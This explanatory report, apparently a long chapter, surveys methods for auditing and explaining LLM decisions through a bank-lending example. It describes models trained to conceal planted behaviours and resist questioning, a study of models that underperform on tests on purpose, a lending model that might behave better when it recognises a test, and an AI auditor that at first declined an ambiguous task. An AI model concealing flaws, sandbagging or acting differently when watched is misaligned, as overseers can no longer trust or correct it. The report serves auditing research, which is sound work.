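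This gap would affect a bank examiner too. If a model penalises career breaks, a tool that outputs "employment" and "instability" may look impressive to someone who already knows about the penalty, but an examiner who doesn't would see those words among hundreds of others. The investigator was a fairly small model, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

Commenters on the LessWrong post about *AuditBench* disagreed about what the results mean for tools that use a model's internals. One was surprised that training models to resist questioning had hurt these tools about as much as the query-only ones, since the training did not target internal tools, and saw the results as a setback for interpretability in auditing. Another agreed that current internal methods don't beat queries, but thought that researchers had explored too little of the field to rule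 out better ones. The results support this second, narrower conclusion, because testing five tools on one base model can't show what access to internals could achieve.

Holders of the weights can also train a model to report its own flaws. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small set of added weights that does this and tests it on AuditBench's models. *WaXup* (2026) is a later method of the same kind. On models trained on documents and given the stronger training against confession, it raised the share of answers that named the planted behaviour by only 0.36 percentage points over its baseline of about 8%.

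AuditBench also contained a flaw that nobody had planted. Some models kept writing after their reply and invented the user's next message. An LLM found this from outputs alone, by reading 11,060 transcripts of earlier audits. The researchers needed the training data to explain and fix the flaw. In the data for the stronger training against confession, an average of 11.2% of the examples contained a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

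### Reading weights and calculating with them

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell what small networks did by reading their raw weights. Critics replied that the report had conflated reading the weights with running code on them. Liu and Yang (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *Computation, not weight access*.

Liu and Yang trained small networks, not LLMs, to predict whether a patient would die within a month of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Each network takes 11 or 20 numbers about a patient and returns one estimate of that risk. The patients were simulated, so Liu and Yang could plant their own relationships, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. The values had no medical meaning, so Astra could not guess the answer from medical knowledge.

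Astra had to describe each network under one of three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained the weights and Astra had no tools. In the second, Astra had a tool that runs code, with the weights loaded. In the third, the tool gave only the network's predictions. The table shows how often Astra recovered the planted relationship in networks of three sizes.

| Access | 353 weights | 3,457 weights | 38,401 weights |
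|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 12 of 12 | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Calculator with the weights | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Calculator with predictions only | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra's reading of the weights began to fail at 1,217 weights, where it recovered five of six relationships, and was unreliable at 3,457. Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, so it instead worked out how the network behaved near one typical patient and assumed the same trends held for everyone. Its calculation was correct for that patient but a poor guide to the rest. Across all sizes, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs with a calculator and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with no such relationship.

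Queries did as well as weights because the task was to find out what the network computes, and predictions answer that directly. Suppose $f(a,b)$ is the network's prediction when the two laboratory values are $a$ and $b$ and everything else stays the same. Four queries measure their joint effect:

$$f(8,8) - f(8,2) - f(2,8) + f(2,2)$$

If each value affected the risk separately, the four terms would cancel to zero. For the relationship that Liu and Yang planted, the result is about 1.6 in log-odds, which is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a risk of $p$. A rise of 1.6 takes a risk of 50% to 83%. Someone with the weights would get the same result from the same four predictions.

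Liu and Yang also tested an audit for bias. They trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. This group made up about 4% of patients, and the network's predictions for them were 1.6 log-odds too low, so a true risk of 50% would be predicted as 17%. With a calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. Its only false alarm on an unbiased network came in a run with the weights.

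Without tools, Astra at first declined this audit in all three runs, on the grounds that the question had no definite answer. After Liu and Yang told it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it found the group in two of three runs, but put the age limit at 70. A low success rate can therefore reflect how the researchers posed the task as well as what the model could see.

Repairing a network is the only task that requires its weights, and the one Astra did worst. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the predictions for the women farmers by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. With the calculator, it raised them by about 1.5 but also shifted other patients' predictions by 0.2 on average. A short script raised the women farmers' predictions slightly more and shifted the others less. Access to the weights lets a bank try to fix a fault, but finding the fault doesn't guarantee that anyone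 can fix it without changing other predictions.

Another recent study found some value in weights. Nusrat and Nusrat, whose results Liu and Yang discuss, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the weights of small networks for planning radiotherapy, and it named the planted flaw in 16 of 18. It did worse with a limited number of queries and no tools. Liu and Yang conclude that an auditor's success depends on how much it can compute and how many queries it can make. Both studies fit that conclusion, but they used different networks and models, so the comparison is rough.

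### A blinded test with queries alone

Simulated patients make an audit easier, because real data contain irregularities that can look like flaws. In a companion paper, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models of four kinds, including logistic regressions and ensembles of decision trees. They then made three flawed copies of each model. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point.

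Liu and Yang added each flaw to the model's output instead of training it in. To reverse a factor, they used

$$f'(x) = f(x) - 2\,\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with that factor at its reference value, such as the absence of a symptom. If the symptom had raised the log-odds by 0.8, it now lowered them by 0.8. Astra audited all 32 models three times each, using only their predictions and without knowing which had flaws.

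Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 models. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang had written for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. Astra had to design its own search, but its prompt named the three kinds, so the test doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected kind.

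Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. It averaged 17 problems per run on those models, compared with 10 on the flawed ones.

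A supervisor could not use such a list to decide whether a model is sound. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but on the unflawed models the first problem listed passed the check in only six runs. A program can use the same query access to check each claim before a person reads it, which is probably the best way to use an auditor of this kind.

Astra's descriptions of the models were faithful but hard to use. It wrote a formula to reproduce each model's predictions. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 95.9% for a formula fitted by an analyst, but they typically had 128 terms, three times as many as the analyst's. Access to the weights made little difference to how faithful the formulas were either. For the two unflawed neural networks, they accounted for 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7%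 without.

Both clinical papers are preprints, and their networks are very different from an LLM. An auditor can systematically vary a network's 20 or 25 numerical inputs and get an exact prediction each time. A loan application in free text has no such list of inputs, and an LLM's answers vary from run to run. The results apply well to a bank's conventional scoring model, which an auditor could test in a similar way without the vendor having to disclose the model's weights. They apply much less to an LLM that reads the application itself.

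### Why the first experiment favours access

Access to training data may explain much of the difference. In the hidden-objective game, agents could search the data, one of the tools Anthropic considered key to winning. AuditBench's investigator and Astra had no such tool. The later experiments are therefore evidence against paying for access to weights to find a flaw, but they don't test whether training data would help.

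The type of model probably mattered too. Sheshadri and colleagues based their document method on the work of Marks and colleagues, and in AuditBench internal tools helped only on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. An experiment on a single model of that type could make internal tools look more useful than they generally are. AuditBench also compared internal tools with stronger alternatives, since it automated two of the query techniques from the earlier game.

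Querying a model is not always the best way to audit it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests through queries alone. They also cite Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's activations before and after it learned a new behaviour. This comparison revealed the subject of the training much more accurately than questioning the model did. An auditor needs the weights of both versions to use this method, and a bank would have them if it had trained an open-weight model on its own lending records.

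That method works partly because training a narrow behaviour into a finished model changes a small, readable part of its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may therefore be easier to find than flaws that develop throughout training. A bias against career breaks could easily develop throughout training, from many unrelated texts. If so, the success rates in AuditBench would overstate how well every tool would find it.

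Sheshadri and colleagues have released their training data along with the 56 models, so researchers can now test some of this by giving the investigator a tool to search the data and measuring how much it helps. The models trained on transcripts would be the most informative, because a search of their data could not turn up a document that describes the flaw.

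## Explaining ordinary behaviour by editing prompts

The refused loan has no planted reason, so an explanation of it can't be scored the way AuditBench scored its auditor. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead score explanations by whether their predictions are correct. If the career-break note caused the refusal, removing it should make refusals rarer, and anyone who can query the model can check this. Their automated system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), ran this kind of check on thousands of odd responses that models gave to ordinary requests.

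### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input is changed. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also says penguins can fly. If it does, the explanation is accurate about the model, even though not all birds can fly; otherwise, it has misled the reader.

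They call the share of correct inferences precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = o(x')\bigr]$$

Here $C$ is the set of changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers, and $o(x')$ is the model's actual output. The bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a lender's model gives high debt as the reason for a refusal. If a reader then correctly predicts the model's decision on eight of ten altered applications, the precision is 80%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on yes/no questions, where random guessing would score 50%. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise.

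Chen and colleagues also point out that a model's raw weights are by definition a perfectly faithful explanation, because they reproduce every output, but a person can't use them to predict anything.

Precision alone can overstate how much an explanation helps, because a reader may predict well just from seeing the original question and answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess first without the explanation and then with it, and counts only the improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with human users and LLM judges.

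### From an odd response to a tested cause

CHIVE first runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly real conversations from the public WildChat collection, and samples 30 responses to each. A second LLM, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that anyone could answer from a single response. This question stays the same throughout, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit a theory.

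An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects a new batch of responses and has another LLM answer the fixed question for each response. Finally, a judge reads the whole record and scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with two parameters named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than "max", then adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit and misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names gave results in between:

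| Parameter names | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The investigator concluded that the pair of names misled the model, because together they suggest the limits of a range. It also ruled out the rest of the script as the cause, since Gemma got the range wrong 93% of the time when given only the function. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did reduced the error rate only to 73%.

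The most thorough investigations cost about $1.90 each in Claude usage: $0.20 to find the behaviour, $0.96 to investigate it and $0.75 to have five judges check the result. A lighter version cost about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study, which must produce 480 responses to test 15 edits, including the original batch. At the higher price, a bank could investigate 1,000 refusals for about $1,900, plus the cost of running its lending model.

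An LLM wrote the investigator's explanations, and many probably omit a cause or get one partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

### Whether reading activations helps

The researchers used those measurements to test tools that read a model's internals. They turned each selected experiment into a claim that its edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out claims with changes in between, because chance could more easily have decided those labels. The false claims were plausible, since the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

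Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text. The models studied were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the test on Gemma.

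The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
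| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for different numbers of tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues also used another LLM, Claude Fable 5, to optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

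The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

### Why a description of activations seldom gives a cause

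The sparse autoencoders described earlier break an activation into features, which researchers then have to label. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activation in ordinary English instead, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between the original $\mathbf{h}$ and the rebuilt version $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$:

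$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2$$

The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. But this training rewards a description only for helping the second copy rebuild the activation. A description such as "Loan application; gap in employment; cautious financial tone" might help it do so without showing whether the gap counted against the applicant.

Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the descriptions Opus had requested explicitly stated the cause. A description did so for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could already infer from the conversation.

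*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the problem by scoring accounts of an activation on how well another model could rebuild the activation from them. The true account scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than fluent accounts with one, two or four wrong facts only 56% to 64% of the time. A description can therefore match the right activation and still contain a false statement about the applicant.

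Natural-language autoencoders invent some details, including phrases that never appeared in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking them by other means. Even an accurate theme can mislead. In one of CHIVE's investigations, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Opus predicted correctly from the conversation alone that changing the default would make a difference. When it also had the descriptions, it wrongly predicted no difference, because they mentioned famous streamers and xqc is one.

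The same tools have done better at finding planted behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors using them found a planted motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools, when neither group could search the training data. Planted behaviour can introduce an idea that is absent from the conversation, and an auditor can notice that idea in the tools' descriptions. But the cause of an ordinary mistake, such as a parameter name, is usually already in the prompt.

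Natural-language autoencoders have also helped to explain behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues questioned how much the tool had contributed to this and three similar discoveries. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. The tool's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, although it was harder to tell which guess was right.

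### What the test leaves out

In CHIVE's test, the predictor could read activations but not change anything. Editing the prompt would have meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict, and editing activations would have come close to that. The result is therefore not evidence against the edits that Karvonen and Marks used to neutralise race and sex, or the interventions that Lindsey and colleagues used to test their graphs. The highest possible score is also unclear, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

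A correct account of a mechanism doesn't always improve predictions of behaviour, which are what the test scores. The trace of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 revealed something new about the model, but someone who hadn't seen the trace could still have predicted that the model would answer 95.

Anyone who can query a model can test an edit directly rather than predict its effect, so internal tools would matter more where no suitable edit exists. A comment added to the forum version of the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, gives the example of a model that avoids causing harm because it treats the situation as a likely test. Similarly, a lending model might recognise a bank examiner's invented applications and treat them more fairly than real ones. The examiner could make the applications more realistic but would not know when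 they were realistic enough. An internal tool might detect that the model was treating them as tests.

Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for such cases, but their results do not directly support this view. They advise treating causal claims based on the tools' outputs as only "suggestive evidence".

### Training a model to predict the effect of edits

The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own response and a claim about an edit to the prompt, and trained it to answer yes or no. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which had acted as its own investigator.

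Both models improved on investigations they had not seen, on simulated conversations from a different source, and on prompts with planted hints, which the training had not covered. In one test, users gave their own opinion on a personal dispute before asking for a verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in every case that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change for 82% of the verdicts that the opinion had changed and 9% of those it had not. The larger model never predicted a change when the opinion had made no difference, but it identified only 11% of the changed verdicts. On the new investigations, both models roughly matched Opus 4.8, which was given the same conversations but no special training.

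A lender would gain more from a model that could suggest causes nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write full explanations. These helped weaker LLMs predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with confident proposals for specific changes that often didn't work.

The yes/no training does not seem to have taught the models to examine their own internals. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite for a related task, in which Qwen3.6-27B was trained to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, partly using CHIVE's method. The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907 at detecting problems such as flattery, lies and cheating on coding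 tasks. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside LLM with no such training scored 0.828 just by reading the conversations, so those two models probably did badly for other reasons as well.

The disagreement matters to a bank that rents its model. If an outside model can learn to predict the lending model as well as the lending model predicts itself, the bank could train an open-weight model on the results of its own queries, provided its contract allows it. If the lending model is better at predicting itself, only someone who can train it could use that advantage. That training might also alter its lending decisions, although Karvonen and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary responses almost unchanged by adding a penalty.

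### Thirty runs on a refused loan

Suppose the American bank's vendor updates the lending model, and the bank repeats its test of the career-break note with CHIVE's 30 runs per version instead of 400. The new model declines the application in 18 of 30 runs with the note and in 12 of 30 without it. The rates are 60% and 40%, and the 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.25$$

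The note's effect could be anything from about −5 to 45 percentage points, so the bank can't yet cite it as a reason. Under CHIVE's thresholds, a claim that the note mattered would count as neither true nor false. Thirty runs were enough for randomNum because the difference was 83 points and the same formula gives a margin of about 14. If the rates in the loan example stayed at 60% and 40%, 185 runs per version would narrow the margin to 10 points, and 400 would narrow it to 7.

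The bank should fix the number of runs in advance. If it kept adding runs until the interval excluded zero, it would too often find an effect that wasn't there. Trying 15 edits creates a similar risk, so the bank should repeat any edit that seems to matter with a new batch of responses. When Karvonen and colleagues had an agent recreate their edits from written descriptions, about 90% of the claims held up.

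Each edit also has to produce an application that someone might submit. An income of $48,000 is $4,000 a month, so debt payments at 41% of income are $1,640. If the bank changes the ratio to 35%, it should also change the payments shown on the bank statement in the file to $1,400, or the model may react to the contradiction. Deleting the career-break note removes both the career break and the presence of a personal note. Replacing it with an equally long note about something irrelevant, such as the best time to telephone, would remove only the career break. Edits to long prompts easily change more than one thing, and a judge in CHIVE rejected about a tenth of the claims for this reason.

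Causes can also combine. In the randomNum case, "max" and "min" each caused few errors when paired with a neutral name, but together they caused many. The bank could look for a similar effect by changing the note and the debt at the same time. In its original tests, the model declined 73% of the time on the full application, 31% without the note and 44% with the lower debt. Suppose it declined 25% of the time with both changes. Then the part of the refusal rate that depends on the combination is

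$$73 - 31 - 44 + 25 = 23 \text{ points}$$

With 400 runs per version, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the combination matters. With 30 runs, it would be about 33 points, and the bank couldn't tell whether the combination matters. Five factors make ten pairs to test, but the bank could start with the factors that mattered most individually.

Some refusals may have no clear cause. Karvonen and colleagues excluded between a third and two-thirds of their claims because the proposed mechanism was too vague. In one example, trivial rewording changed the name of a story's hero. Putting the excluded claims back did not improve the tools' results. A bank cannot exclude such cases, because it has to give accurate reasons to every applicant it refuses.

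Sampling responses, editing the application, counting refusals and having another LLM judge the evidence require only queries, so a bank could do all of this with a rented model. Of the methods in this case, only the three tools and self-prediction training need more access.

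## What published weights and training data add

A lender can run test queries on a rented model only while the vendor still offers it. If the refused applicant complains a year later, after the vendor has replaced the model twice, what the lender can show her or an examiner depends on whether it used a closed model on the vendor's servers, an open-weight model on its own machines, or a fully open model.

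### The same refusal a year later

A lender with a hosted model can keep its logs, including any documents the system retrieved, and the results of tests it ran at the time. If it ran the 2,000 queries behind the third draft notice, it can still show the applicant that removing the career-break note cut refusals from 73% to 31%. But if she now asks whether her spelling counted against her, the lender can't find out unless someone tested spelling at the time. The version name in the logs is weak evidence because vendors can change a model without notice.

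A lender that runs an open-weight model can store the weights file and test the spelling a year later. An examiner can check that the stored file is the published one by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if any part of a file changes. If the lender has trained the model further, the examiner needs the lender's own version.

| What the lender could show after a year | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
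|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, documents and reply | If it saved them | If it saved them | If it saved them |
| A counterfactual nobody tested at the time | Only if the vendor still runs that version | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients and activations | Only with the vendor's help | Yes | Yes |
| Training texts related to the output | Only with the vendor's help | Only from the lender's own further training | Yes, by searching the published data |

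### What can prevent an exact re-run

Even with the weights, the lender may not get the same reply again, partly because the software draws each token at random. It does this using numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed, and a lender that saves the seed can generate the same numbers again. The main commercial services don't give customers full control over the draw.

Rounding can also give the same application slightly different scores, because the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order in which a processor adds numbers can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. The lender must also record the numerical precision, because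 operators often run a model at 8 bits per weight instead of 16 to save memory.

These differences matter more for long replies. Suppose rounding changes one token draw in 1,000, even with the same seed. A verdict in the first token would almost always come out the same. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, the chance that at least one differs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

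One different word can change the reasoning that follows. The lender can avoid this by saving the original reasoning, feeding it back into the model and computing how likely the model was to give the verdict after that text.

Weights can't replace a lost prompt or the original version of a web page that has changed since the model read it. A lender that kept only the weights would be worse off than one that used a hosted model and kept complete logs. An exact re-run confirms that the record is genuine but explains little by itself. To find out which details affected the output, the lender still has to alter the application and run the model again.

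### Reading activations while the model runs

Lenders that run their own models usually rely on an inference engine, software that handles many requests quickly. One popular engine, vLLM, doesn't give users access to activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds this access. The plug-in can save chosen activations without affecting the reply, or change them while the model runs, which is the kind of change Karvonen and Marks made to neutralise race and sex.

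A configuration file specifies which attention heads, the units that carry out attention, the plug-in examines. One example file lists 41 heads in a model from IBM's Granite family. The plug-in measures how much of these heads' attention goes to the operator's instructions rather than to the user's text. A low score may mean that the text contains instructions of its own, such as "approve this application" hidden in a bank statement.

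IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes a hypothetical bank whose model recommends a rival's product 1% of the time, and suggests that the tool would identify the connections responsible and correct them. The technical paper doesn't support this. Users must work out which internal states matter, a step that Ko and colleagues leave outside the project. The paper also lists demonstrations without measuring how often the tool finds a cause.

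Ko and colleagues also warn that saving too many activations slows the engine. A lender has little need to save them for every application, because it can recompute them from the stored prompt and weights with only small rounding differences.

### Matching an output to training text

With the training data, an analyst can also investigate where an output came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in its training data. The tool comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that publishes the fully open OLMo models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

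Scanning all of that for every reply would take far too long, so Ai2 sorted every position in the data in advance, by the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the software repeatedly halves the range it has to search, as a person does with a dictionary, and needs about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. If the data don't contain the whole phrase, the longest opening part that they do contain must be next to the place where the phrase would have stood. The software can therefore find the longest match from any starting word with one lookup. It processes a reply in five steps:

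1. Find every passage that occurs in the data, consists of whole words, doesn't run past the end of a sentence and isn't part of a longer match.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each passage, and keep the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. The software keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
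4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the prompt and the reply.

On 98 replies averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds per reply.

The tool works well for checking facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a reply about the singer Celine Dion, whose matches include passages about her birthplace and her 1988 Eurovision win. If a lending model quoted a rule, an analyst could look for the same wording in an outdated regulation.

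A refusal is harder to trace. For a reply of 40 tokens, the software would keep two passages, perhaps "debt payments are high" and "a short time in the job", and retrieve some personal finance pages. The model might have written the same words without those pages, because many others use similar phrases. Its decision might depend more on texts that express the same idea in other words. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as support for its claims.

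Two later studies illustrate these limits. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by an OLMo model and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. Decisions are short, which probably explains some of the difference, but the matches still reveal almost nothing about them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

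### Estimating the influence of a training text

Influence functions address the causal question directly. They estimate how an output would have changed if training had left out a particular text. Retraining the model once for each text would be impossibly expensive, so researchers approximate the effect from gradients:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training text and $z'$ is the output. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how much a small change in each weight would change the model's prediction error on a text. $H$ measures how sharply the average error on the training data curves as the weights change. A positive score means training on the text made the output more likely.

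Suppose a model has two weights, the output has the gradient (2, 1), and two training texts have the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −2). Without $H$, the scores are $2 + 1 = 3$ and $2 - 2 = 0$, so only the first text seems to matter. If the error curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, including $H$ divides the first weight's term by four. The scores become $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ and $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, so the second text matters as much as the first, in the opposite direction. For an LLM, $H$ would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it, and the approximation can change how the texts rank.

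The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are useful anyway. They trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removing from one model's data the sentences they had identified as containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. If only the model trained on all the data learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences should rank among the most influential.

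For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the missing set. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as those that mentioned Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead people to blame or remove the wrong data. Their project took 1,730 hours of processor time, including failed runs, even though they scored only samples of about five million sentences. Liu and colleagues consider the method unworkable for trillions of tokens.

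The scores are more reliable for large groups of texts. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences at random. Removing sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test reduced accuracy less. This is another reason not to treat matching words as causes, although OLMoTrace looks for exact passages rather than shared vocabulary.

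A lender may be unable to trace a refusal to particular training texts. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes that each text contributes less as the training set grows, so removing a few has little effect. The lender has a better chance of tracing the refusal if it trained the model further on, say, 5,000 of its own past decisions. Each decision has more influence in a small set, and the lender has those records whether or not the original training data are public.

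### What researchers have learned from open models

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) says that the institute's releases made several independent studies possible and that a fully open model was essential to all of them. The papers support this for some of the findings.

The study of clinical bias appears to be Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They asked OLMo-7B to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real American patients. The researchers then copied activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" into one layer of the model. When they doubled the strength of these activations, every invented patient was a man. They chose OLMo because GPT-4's internals are closed. The experiment required only weights, so any suitable open-weight model would have worked.

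Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *What's in a Name?* that models often infer what a drug does from the ending of its name, and accept an invented antibiotic called "dimicillin" as real. They measured this from token probabilities, which excluded many closed models. Two of the three models in that analysis had published weights but not training data. The researchers needed the third model's training data to show that this model, OLMo, relied more on the whole name for drugs that appeared often in training, though the correlation was weak. OLMo's explanations rarely revealed the shortcut, mentioning the ending in three of 56 cases where it chose the right definition for a real drug and the ending mattered most.

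The third study depended entirely on training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data for reworded test questions. They found equivalents for every problem in one programming test and for 76% of those in another. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool that Ai2 built to remove test questions from part of the data, but when the researchers reproduced Ai2's procedure, it caught no more than 6% of the equivalents. Training on reworded questions, at the rate the researchers estimated for real data, raised scores on unseen questions from one reasoning test by 10 to 11 points.

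This result could help a lender choose a model, because it shows that a vendor's test scores may overstate what the model can do. It doesn't help the lender explain a refusal, and none of the three studies traced an individual decision to its source in the training data.

### Arguments for and against choosing an open model

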